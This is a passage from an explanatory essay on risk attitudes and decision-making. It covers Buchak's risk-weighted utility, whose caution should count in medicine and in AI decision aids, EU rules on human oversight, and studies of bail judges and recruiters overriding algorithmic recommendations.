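Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected values only when the analyst can't work through the biases with the person in interactive sessions. That limit is sensible because the correction relies on estimates of how people in general behave, and a particular patient may be unusual. Their experiment is good evidence that the adjustments are about the right size to reconcile two sets of answers, but much weaker evidence that the reconciled answers are what people really want. A patient might give death double weight because she thinks it deserves that weight.

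Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of treating inconsistent choices. They argue that economists who use it imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell, and then try to work out what that person wants. Nobody has explained this inner person's psychology or why its wishes should have authority.

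In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had been given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose either a mug or money, typically valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so at least one of these valuations seems wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. An analyst who picks $3.12 because it is free of loss aversion is judging which feelings should count, and may be presenting that judgment as the student's own.

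*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later philosophical article, replies that correction can be defended without assuming an inner rational person. It relies on structural rationality, roughly the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. On this view, an analyst can point out that two of someone's choices conflict without claiming to have found a hidden self who made the right one.

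A clash between a person's attitudes to risk can usually be fixed in more than one way. A man who refuses one gamble but accepts a series of a hundred could become consistent either by taking single gambles or by no longer wanting the series. The analyst needs some further reason to prefer one change over the other, and the man's own view is an obvious place to look for it.

### Caution as a way of pursuing a goal

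In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that caution is a reasonable preference. On her account, two people can want the same things equally, agree on all the probabilities, and still reasonably choose differently. One may prefer to make sure of a decent result, while the other takes a chance on the best one.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate a disagreement about risk with two people planning dinner. Nate and Kate both think a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. They have the same tastes and beliefs, so neither can correct the other by pointing to a fact about the food or the chance of getting a table.

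Buchak's theory is called risk-weighted expected utility. It adds a function, r, that describes how much a person cares about the better outcomes given how likely they are. For an action with two outcomes, the formula is

value = u(failure) + r(p) × [u(success) − u(failure)]

where p is the chance of success and u is the value of each outcome. The person starts with the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least, and adds the improvement that success would bring, weighted by r(p). If there are more outcomes, she goes up from the worst to the best and weights each improvement by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has an r(p) below p.

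Buchak often uses r(p) = p². A 50% chance of success then gets a weight of 0.25, and the running example is worth −60 + 0.25 × 160 = −20. The person breaks even when p² × 160 = 60, which requires a chance of success of about 61%, compared with 37.5% for a risk-neutral person.

This function values a gamble as if the person played it twice and kept the worse result. In the running example, she keeps a success only if both plays succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, so she averages 25 − 45 = −20.

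The theory can also make sense of a well-known set of choices that expected utility theory can't. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% | none |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | none | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | none | 90% |

Option A pays $1 million for certain. Option B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Offered A or B, and then C or D, most people choose A and D. Suppose nothing has a value of 0, $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million has a value of v. Under expected utility theory, choosing A over B means that 1 is more than 0.89 + 0.1v, so 0.1v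 is less than 0.11. Choosing D over C means that 0.1v is more than 0.11, so no value of v fits both choices.

With r(p) = p² and v = 2, however, A is worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth about 0.012 and D 0.02. The person prefers A and D, as most people do. She cares about the 1% chance of nothing in B because A guarantees her a prize, whereas with C or D she will probably get nothing anyway. Whether she is being rational is still in dispute. That most people choose as she does doesn't prove she is rational, but it does put some of the burden of proof on those who say she is making a mistake.

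### Does this kind of caution survive the long run?

Thoma argues that Buchak's theory can't justify much everyday caution. She first notes that the theory handles Samuelson's colleague very well, since it can recommend refusing one bet and accepting a hundred. The same is true of the running example, where with r(p) = p², one action is worth −20 and so are two together. Four are still worth less than zero, five are worth slightly more than zero, and 100 are worth about 1,549. As the number of actions grows, the value per action approaches its ordinary average of 20.

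But in real life, people usually face risky choices one after another rather than as a package. A commuter has to decide every morning whether to risk the unreliable train, and whether she should depends on how she connects today's choice with later ones.

A resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it. Faced with the running example on 100 days, she prefers taking every gamble to taking none, so she takes today's. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and treats each choice as if the series started there. On the last day she will face a single gamble worth −20 and refuse it. Knowing this, she treats the day before as the last one that matters and refuses then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so she refuses all 100, although at the start she would have paid up to about 1,549 to commit herself to taking them.

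Defenders of theories like Buchak's have often recommended resolute choice because it avoids this sort of waste. Thoma adds that rational people should try to choose as they would if they considered all the decisions in their lives together. If so, a resolute person should ignore risk in most small gambles, even unrelated ones, and would behave almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends. Buchak's theory would then not justify the refusals of small gambles that made it attractive.

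A defender of the theory could reply that people are free to consider their choices one at a time, or that they needn't always stick to a plan. Thoma thinks this would make the theory nearly useless as a guide, because the same attitude to risk would permit taking every gamble, none, or only some, depending on how the person happened to group them.

This is a serious problem for the theory, but it less clearly proves that the person is irrational, since she could have good reasons for caution that no simple formula captures. Still, Thoma and Rabin reach similar conclusions about small stakes from quite different theories. If a person will face many small, independent gambles and cares about how they turn out overall, it is hard to find a plausible theory under which she can reasonably refuse them all.

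Thoma's argument is explicitly about small gambles. The risk of a dangerous operation doesn't average out over a lifetime of everyday choices, because nothing else in the patient's life is large enough to offset it.

### Losses that cannot be averaged out

The calculation for 100 actions also assumes that the person can keep going after a bad start. Suppose a woman has 120 in savings and can't borrow. If her first two actions fail, which happens a quarter of the time, she runs out of money and has to stop, even though the full series gains 2,000 on average. Someone with 6,000 could afford to fail 100 times in a row.

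Samuelson considered the extreme case of a person who is barely surviving and might find any loss unbearable. Such a person would refuse even a series of a thousand good bets, because making the series longer reduces the chance of an overall loss but never removes it.

Repeating a gamble can even make it riskier. Suppose an action brings a modest gain 99% of the time and ruins the person the other 1%. Someone who takes it once will probably be fine, but someone who plans to take it 100 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined at some point. Repeating a good gamble makes it safer when later successes can make up for earlier losses, but a ruined person has no later successes.

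The arguments against caution are therefore compatible with being cautious about ruin. Rabin's theorem makes refusing small, favorable bets look unreasonable because a person who refused them would have to be absurdly afraid of large losses, but it doesn't show that she should be relaxed about losing everything she has.

### Telling the two apart

An observer who sees only a refusal can't tell whether it was a mistake. A few further facts help a lot.

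The most useful test is whether the person will face many similar gambles and cares about the total. A venture fund that rejects 100 small, unrelated projects because each might lose money is very likely making a mistake, but a founder who declines to put her house into one project may not be. Sometimes it isn't obvious who is repeating the gamble. A surgeon performs an operation hundreds of times, while each patient undergoes it once. Philosophers disagree about whose position should decide how much risk to take, a question known as the moral proxy problem.

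It also matters whether the person can recover from failure. A football team that fails on fourth down will get other chances, but a patient who dies in surgery won't. Many losses fall between these extremes. A failed investment may lose a manager little money but end her career, so whether a loss is recoverable depends on everything the person stands to lose, including what the aid's payoff figures leave out.

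Caution is easiest to call a mistake when everyone agrees on a single goal and one option is more likely to achieve it. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who accidentally picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake, because she would surely rather pay less. The choice between two advisers for the same €1 prize was like this, and so are most fourth downs. But people don't agree on how to rank an apple against a chocolate bar, or a longer life against a few safer years at home. An analyst who calls a patient's refusal a mistake in a case like that may only mean that he would have chosen differently.

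Finally, someone can ask the person. The man who counts losses double could look at the figures for one action and for 100, and say whether he would still decline each time. If he says he had never thought about the total and would rather take the gambles, his refusals were mistakes by his own standards. If he says he understands the figures but dreads each failure too much to go through 50 of them, his refusals reflect something he values, and the case for correcting him is much weaker.

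This test can mislead because the man's answer could easily change with a small difference in how the question is put, as the students' valuations of mugs did. He is more likely to say yes if the analyst shows him only the total for 100 actions, and more likely to say no if the analyst describes each of the 50 failures. It would be better to show him both descriptions, in either order, and ask again on another day. If he still refuses, that should count as his preference, even if a risk-neutral person would say he gives up a lot. If his answer keeps changing, he probably doesn't have a settled preference yet, and the analyst shouldn't assume he secretly wants to act.

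## Whose attitude to risk should count?

Suppose an aid gives an operation a 60% chance of success. As in the running example, the patient values success at 100 and failure at a loss of 60, and declining leaves her as she is. She counts losses double, which puts her break-even probability at about 54.5%, so she would accept. Her surgeon would have a failed operation on his record, and he counts the loss triple. His break-even probability is 180/280, or about 64%, so he would decline. The hospital performs the operation thousands of times and cares about the average result. It breaks even at 37.5% and would go ahead.

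All three believe the aid's prediction. They disagree because the surgeon makes the decision, the patient bears the outcome, and the hospital looks at total outcomes. If the hospital overrides the surgeon here, the patient gets the operation she wants. But if the prediction dropped to 50%, she would decline too, and an override would impose on her a gamble that only the hospital likes.

### The doctor's caution

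The surgeon may have information that the aid lacks, which is a good reason to listen to him. His dislike of risk is a much weaker reason. The patient has to live with the result, so if she would accept the risk, it is hard to see why his attitude should stop her.

Doctors' attitudes to risk seem to affect the care patients get. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* cites a finding by Pines and colleagues that risk-averse doctors were more likely than risk-seeking ones to admit patients with acute chest pain.

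In a 2013 telephone survey, 1,568 French family doctors rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* (Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou, 2018) reports that they averaged 5.1 for their own health and 3.3 for their patients' health. The gap could be paternalism, or it could be a sensible correction if doctors know they are bolder about health than most people. No patients were surveyed, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

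More worryingly, it also found that doctors who were more cautious about their own health tended to be more cautious about their patients' health. There would be no obvious reason for this if they were matching their patients' attitudes. Some of the correlation may come from doctors who give high or low numbers to every question, but it still suggests that a patient's treatment depends partly on her doctor's temperament.

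### Deferring to the patient

The philosopher Nicholas Makins argues that the patient's attitude should count. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, imagines a patient who has either a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease, and a doctor who can't tell which. A treatment cures the disease but has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Withholding it leads to the best result if the condition is harmless and the worst if it isn't, while giving it leads to a middling result either way. A risk-averse patient therefore has an extra reason to want the treatment. (Caution doesn't always favour doing less.)

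Doctors already accept that the patient should judge how bad a side effect or a disability would be. Makins gives two reasons for this. The first is autonomy. A doctor who must choose for a patient can respect her right to run her own life by trying to make the choice she would make. The second is welfare. Getting what she prefers is either part of being well off or, because people usually know what is good for them, good evidence of it. Both reasons also apply to the patient's attitude to risk. A doctor who adopts her view of the outcomes but applies his own level of caution may not make the choice she would make.

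Makins sees two difficulties with doctors adopting a patient's attitude to risk. The first is that some theorists, including Buchak, treat that attitude as a way of pursuing goals rather than something a person wants, and doctors needn't copy everything about how a patient makes decisions, such as a habit of agonising for weeks. The second is that people can dislike their own attitudes. One patient always plays safe and regrets the benefits she misses, while another gambles habitually and thinks himself foolhardy. It would be odd for a doctor to gamble on his behalf just because the patient usually gambles.

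Makins therefore revises his view and argues that doctors should defer to the attitude to risk that the patient would endorse on reflection. This deals with both difficulties, because people can have wishes about their attitudes to risk even if those attitudes aren't wishes themselves.

The revision can change the decision. Suppose the woman who counts losses double wishes she counted them only one and a half times. Her break-even probability would then be 90/190, or about 47%. At a predicted 50% chance of success, she would decline under her present attitude but accept under the one she wishes she had. A doctor could apparently override her refusal by appealing to that wish.

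Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, accepts that doctors may have reason to defer to a patient's attitude to risk when she endorses it, but finds it less clear that they should defer to her wish for a different one. This seems right, since someone who wishes she were brave enough to skydive doesn't necessarily want to be pushed out of the plane. When a patient wishes her attitude were different, her doctor has good reason to discuss it with her, but not to act as if she had already changed.

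*Reconsidering risk attitudes* (Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) makes three further objections. The first is that doctors can't easily find out what attitude a patient would endorse. Makins points out that financial planners measure their clients' attitudes to risk, so something similar should be possible in medicine. But people's attitudes to financial risk are a poor guide to their attitudes to health risk. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* found that people generally tolerated less risk in health decisions than in financial ones, whereas the French doctors were more willing to risk their own health than their money. More encouragingly, *Novel assessment* also found that patients, carers and staff could all discuss structured questions about risk and make decisions based on them. A doctor can probably get a rough idea of a patient's present attitude by asking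 about the decision she faces. Finding out what she would endorse on reflection is harder if she has never thought about it, and may be impossible if she is unconscious.

Their second objection is that the process has no clear end. A patient may wish she were bolder, but suspect that the wish comes from her impatient family and wish she didn't have it. Someone could always ask about a further wish, but in practice few people have more than one or two layers of such wishes, and a doctor can stop when the patient reports no more doubts.

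The third and more serious objection is that if only attitudes people have reflected on count as autonomous, a doctor could disregard the attitude to risk of anyone who hasn't reflected on it, which is most people. Makins's view would then be more paternalistic than it looks. A simple fix would be to accept the patient's present attitude unless she says she is unhappy with it.

Some attitudes may also be unreasonable. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) objects that medicine isn't purely about satisfying preferences, and that an objective measure of health could conflict with what a patient wants. Makins accepts that people may make unwise choices for themselves, but leaves open whether a doctor choosing for someone else should follow an irrational attitude. Replying to critics in *Defending deference* (2023), he concedes that views which tie welfare or autonomy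 closely to people's actual preferences have trouble with preferences that seem obviously bad for them. The objection is somewhat persuasive when an unconscious patient was known to be reckless, but much less so when a competent patient refuses an operation, because people keep the right to decide for themselves even if they decide badly.

Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, worry that deference could make doctors less curious about what patients want, especially in mental health care. A doctor who records that a patient is "risk-averse" may never learn that her real fear is depending on her daughter after the operation. That fear concerns an outcome that the aid's payoffs may have left out.

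### When nobody knows the patient's attitude

For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in his carpool are broken. He would need his passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but he could fix the belts and make everyone late without asking, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

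Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the rule is right in general. It treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving her of a chance of something better, which is already a cautious view. For example, a client whose planner invests too timidly can fairly complain about the money she never made.

The rule also requires a safe option, and doctors can misidentify it. For example, a surgeon might decline a kidney for a patient who is more likely to die if she keeps waiting than if she accepts it. Even a very cautious patient might want that kidney, so not knowing her attitude to risk is no reason to decline it.

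### The moral proxy problem

The same question arises when a machine makes decisions for people, because it often isn't clear which human it is acting for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine could stand in for its user, for the person who used to do the job, or for someone who controls many such machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

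Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves more lives on average, 1.5 rather than 1, but she thinks many people would choose the first even if every life counts equally, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She adds that a risk-neutral machine would have to choose the second even if the chance of saving three were only 34%, because the average would still be 1.02 lives.

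If the machine stands in for a single human coordinator, it should be able to apply that person's level of caution. People reasonably differ about risk, so designers might let users adjust that level, as some philosophers have proposed for the ethics of self-driving cars.

The designer's choice is different, because the same program will decide every case. Over 100 independent emergencies, always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the second policy saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%. She concludes that a designer who insisted on the safe option would be unreasonably cautious, so a machine that stands in for the designer should be risk-neutral in each case.

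She makes the same argument about a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such choices, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

When the odds are close, the argument works only over a large number of cases. In the 34% version of the rescue example, the gamble would still save fewer people than the safe option about 46% of the time over 100 emergencies. The designer would need over 30,000 emergencies to be 99.5% sure that the gamble would save more people. A car regulator might deal with that many similar choices, but a single hospital might not.

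Thoma also restricts her argument to machines that can assign precise probabilities to the outcomes, and her totals assume that the cases are independent. Medical aids often don't meet these conditions. If an aid overestimates the odds of success, a hospital that follows it in every case may just accumulate losses.

### Who gets the total?

In both of Thoma's examples, the person whose caution is at issue is risking other people's lives. The coordinator isn't trapped in either wreck, and the driver is safe in either lane, so their caution is more like the surgeon's than the patient's.

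It helps to ask what the people at risk would want. Imagine a woman who knows she will be one of the four people whose lives depend on the rescue centre, but doesn't know which. If the team always goes to the first accident, her chance of being saved is 1/4, or 25%. If it always goes to the second, her chance is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. However cautious she is, she should want the team to go to the second. The single person at the first accident would disagree once she knew where she was, but until then the risk-neutral policy is better for everyone. This is a stronger argument for overriding the coordinator than the higher expected number of lives saved alone.

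This reasoning doesn't apply to the patient who declines at 50%. If 100 patients like her have the operation, the hospital can be almost sure of a good total, but the 50 who gain 100 each don't compensate the 50 who lose 60 each. The man in the previous section kept all the winnings from his 100 gambles. Each patient takes only one gamble, which she values at −10, and the hospital's good total doesn't make that gamble any better for her.

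A bank collects the profits and losses on thousands of loans, so the total matters a great deal to it. A loan officer who rejects good loans because each might fail is being cautious with the bank's money, and the bank has a good case for overruling him. A patient who refuses surgery bears most of the consequences himself and can't spread the risk over thousands of operations, so the case for overruling him is much weaker.

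Thoma doesn't say whether machines should generally adopt their users' attitude to risk or their designers'. If machines are as risk-averse as their users, designers must knowingly release products that will almost certainly cause more deaths. If machines are risk-neutral, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and users may feel responsible for decisions they would never have made. She points out that designers usually make such machines maximise the average value of some goal, and so have already adopted their own attitude to risk without much discussion.

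### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design AI systems that act for a user with little supervision. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is built to get good results, and its developer either fixes its attitude to risk or limits which attitudes can be chosen.

Whether a tool or a proxy is better depends partly on why the user is cautious. Suppose a financial adviser makes a wild bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client is cautious only as a way of ending up with enough money, she has lost nothing, which favours a tool. If she minds having her savings gambled at all, she has lost something even though she is richer, which favours a proxy.

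In the running example, a proxy for someone who counts losses double would decline at 50%, while a risk-neutral tool would act. A proxy would also copy her mistakes. If she judges every investment separately and rejects each risky one, the proxy will too, and she may retire with much less than she would have wanted.

A tool could avoid this and still leave her some choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of three model portfolios published by the broker Charles Schwab. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss would have been 14% in the first and 44% in the second. A cautious investor can see how much less the conservative portfolio earned and still choose it, but none of the three suits someone who wants to hold only cash.

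They think the proxy model is more plausible when the system speaks for its user, for example by sending emails in her name. Even then, they would let developers rule out unreasonable attitudes to risk, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy a reckless driver.

A decision aid that only reports a probability avoids much of this problem, because users can compare the number with their own break-even probability. An aid that recommends an action needs a threshold, and that threshold reflects somebody's attitude to risk. For example, recommending surgery at a 50% chance of success doesn't reflect the attitude of a patient who counts losses double. The aid's designers could instead show the prediction and let the patient set the threshold.

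### What the law protects

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard or reverse its output. The Act lists credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients among its high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

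Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, a hospital or bank will find it hard to make a high-risk decision aid's answer final in every case, because the article protects the human overseer's power to override it. The overseer will often be the doctor or loan officer, and the article doesn't specify whose attitude to risk he should use. A doctor could therefore override the aid because of his own caution as well as out of caution on the patient's behalf.

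Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the person a decision is about by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

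Informed consent sets a stricter limit in medicine. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) notes that in the UK, the law and the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, require doctors to involve patients in decisions about treatment and get their consent first. If a competent adult refuses an operation, no one is entitled to perform it just because the predicted chance of success is high or because she wishes she were braver.

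The requirement of consent protects a patient who wants to refuse a treatment better than one who wants to accept it. She can refuse an operation, but she generally can't make a particular surgeon perform it. The doctor also has to set out the reasonable options before they can discuss them, and his own caution may lead him to leave some out. If a donor kidney is offered for her at night and he turns it down without asking her, she never gets the chance to consent.

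## Do decisions improve when the prediction overrules the person?

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until his trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Nor does anyone find out whether an operation would have succeeded if the surgeon declines to perform it, or whether a loan would have been repaid if the bank refuses it. A person who declines to act when a decision aid predicts a good chance of success may be right to doubt the prediction, but there is no outcome to check it against.

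An aid can look better or worse than it is when people override it, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed its advice. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 8 miss a court date or get arrested again, so the algorithm's advice seems to fail 10% of the time. If she jailed the other 20 because they had threatened witnesses, perhaps 15 would have caused trouble, and the algorithm alone would have failed 23% of the time. If she jailed them because she was in a bad mood, perhaps none would have, and the algorithm alone would have failed 8% of the time.

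Bail is a good subject for this research because courts decide a huge number of cases and judges have a fairly narrow goal, which is to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). Jailing a defendant is the cautious choice because releasing him risks misconduct.

### Learning from lenient judges

Many courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release far more people than others, which lets researchers see what happens when defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed are released.

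Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see 12% of those they release misbehave, judges who release 80% see 13%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. If the trend continues, 15% would misbehave if everyone were released. A researcher can extrapolate in the same way using only defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff. This gives an estimate of the misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everyone below that cutoff, including people whom most judges would have jailed.

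This only partly solves the problem, because the line might bend where there are no data. The method also works only if cases reach decision-makers at random and at least a few decision-makers rarely decline them. Patients don't usually reach surgeons at random, and if every surgeon turns down a certain kind of patient, there is no lenient surgeon to learn from.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions made by a machine-learning model, relying partly on the random assignment of cases to judges. Following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime and racial disparities would also have fallen, which makes it less likely that the judges were trading accuracy for other goals.

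These gains are large, but they are the best figures from a simulation, and no court used the model to release anyone. The simulation also compares the model with judges' own decisions, so it doesn't show what happens when judges see a prediction and reject it.

### Judges who set the algorithm aside

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain him, which they were free to reject. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining. Because the algorithm recommended release much more often, the two kinds of departure were about equally common,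 with judges more cautious than the algorithm in roughly 10% of all cases and bolder in roughly 9%.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that caution would not count as a mistake. If a judge released 75% of defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more cautious than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order therefore performs as well as the algorithm, and she does worse only if she detains lower-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones.

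By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their departures from it raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra offences a year. The other 10% did better. The journal version of the paper reports the same shares.

Angelova and colleagues observed what released defendants did, but they had to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm. If they had assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by fitting a line through the judges' results. Even when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when they weighted each offence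 by its cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed court dates in exchange for fewer serious crimes.

A more striking but much less certain claim in the paper is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random. The standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly all of them. The claim depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if judges released everyone, compared with the 15.9% of released defendants who did. If both figures are right, judges were jailing people who were safer than the ones they released. But the first figure has a standard error of one percentage point, and another method of estimating it gives 13.5%, so the exact difference is unreliable.

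The comparison doesn't directly show what would happen if the algorithm overruled only the judges' refusals to release, because it also reverses some of their decisions to release. The published figures do allow a rough calculation. Among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 14% of those the judges released misbehaved. The estimate for the whole group, including those the judges jailed, is 13.8%. Together, these figures imply that only about 10% of the jailed defendants in this group would have misbehaved if released, so they look no more dangerous than those the judges released. But the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so this is only weak evidence that overriding the refusals would have done no harm.

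### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the other judges, to see what set the better ones apart. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points on average, and the better group lowered it by 1.5.

The better judges departed from the algorithm at least as often as the weaker judges. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits using only the information that the algorithm has, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, and found that both groups used it in almost the same way. The two models would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges made better decisions than the model of their own habits, while the weaker judges made worse decisions than theirs. So the weaker judges would have improved by consistently following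 their own usual rules, and whatever else they considered in individual cases did harm.

Some of these other considerations are visible in the data. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicts misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release defendants for whom court staff had noted a specific danger, though such notes do predict misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and better judges to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

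Weaker judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the violent one. This temporary caution is hard to defend as an attitude to risk, because a judge who thinks that releasing a dangerous person is much worse than jailing a harmless one has no reason to think so only in some weeks.

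Years of experience, a law degree, political party and time as a prosecutor didn't predict which judges were better at overruling the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among the eight characteristics tested. With that many tests, there is about a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck. A judge's own record is more informative, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half, after allowing for noise. A court could therefore learn something about which judges improve on the algorithm, but only after each had decided many cases.

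Bail judges may be unusually easy for an algorithm to outperform. In this city, they generally decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A surgeon who has examined a patient has more information. But Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. However, they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues' finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

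### Following the aid for protection

People may follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without making better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon after it they returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves from voters.

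The same motive can make judges bolder. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point out that the algorithm agreed.

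If this is right, a hospital or court might get many of the benefits of an override without taking the decision away from anyone. A surgeon who fears blame for a failed operation may be willing to go ahead once an official recommendation is on file. But the recommendation can protect the surgeon from blame just as well when it is wrong.

### Hiring against the test

Employers have missing outcomes too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began giving an online test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Recruiters could still hire whomever they liked.

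The median worker in these jobs stayed 99 days, much of it in paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay longer. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among those who had left by the end of the data, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences probably understate how informative the test was, because recruiters who hired a yellow or red applicant had presumably seen something good in that person.

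Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases where a recruiter hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour. Recruiters who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after allowing for the scores of everyone who had applied. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions weren't associated with higher productivity, so recruiters weren't giving up long service for faster work.

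This evidence comes from what hired workers actually did, which is an advantage over a simulation. But nobody assigned recruiters at random to make many or few exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers. If three green applicants turn down a dull job and the recruiter hires a yellow one, she appears to have rejected the test's advice even though she followed it as far as she could. Workers may also quickly leave a workplace that good applicants avoid, so some of the bad results could be due to the job rather than the recruiter's judgment. The researchers tried to limit these problems, but only an experiment could remove them.

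The study also shows that some recruiters used their freedom to overrule the prediction badly on average, though many of their individual exceptions may have been good. For example, a recruiter who made three excellent exceptions and seven poor ones would look bad in these data, but a firm that banned exceptions would also lose the three excellent ones.

### People who catch the aid's mistakes

The best argument for letting people overrule a prediction tool is that they may notice when it has gone wrong. Researchers had a chance to test this at a child maltreatment hotline, where an algorithm scores risk to help staff decide which reports need investigation. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes showed staff a miscalculated score.

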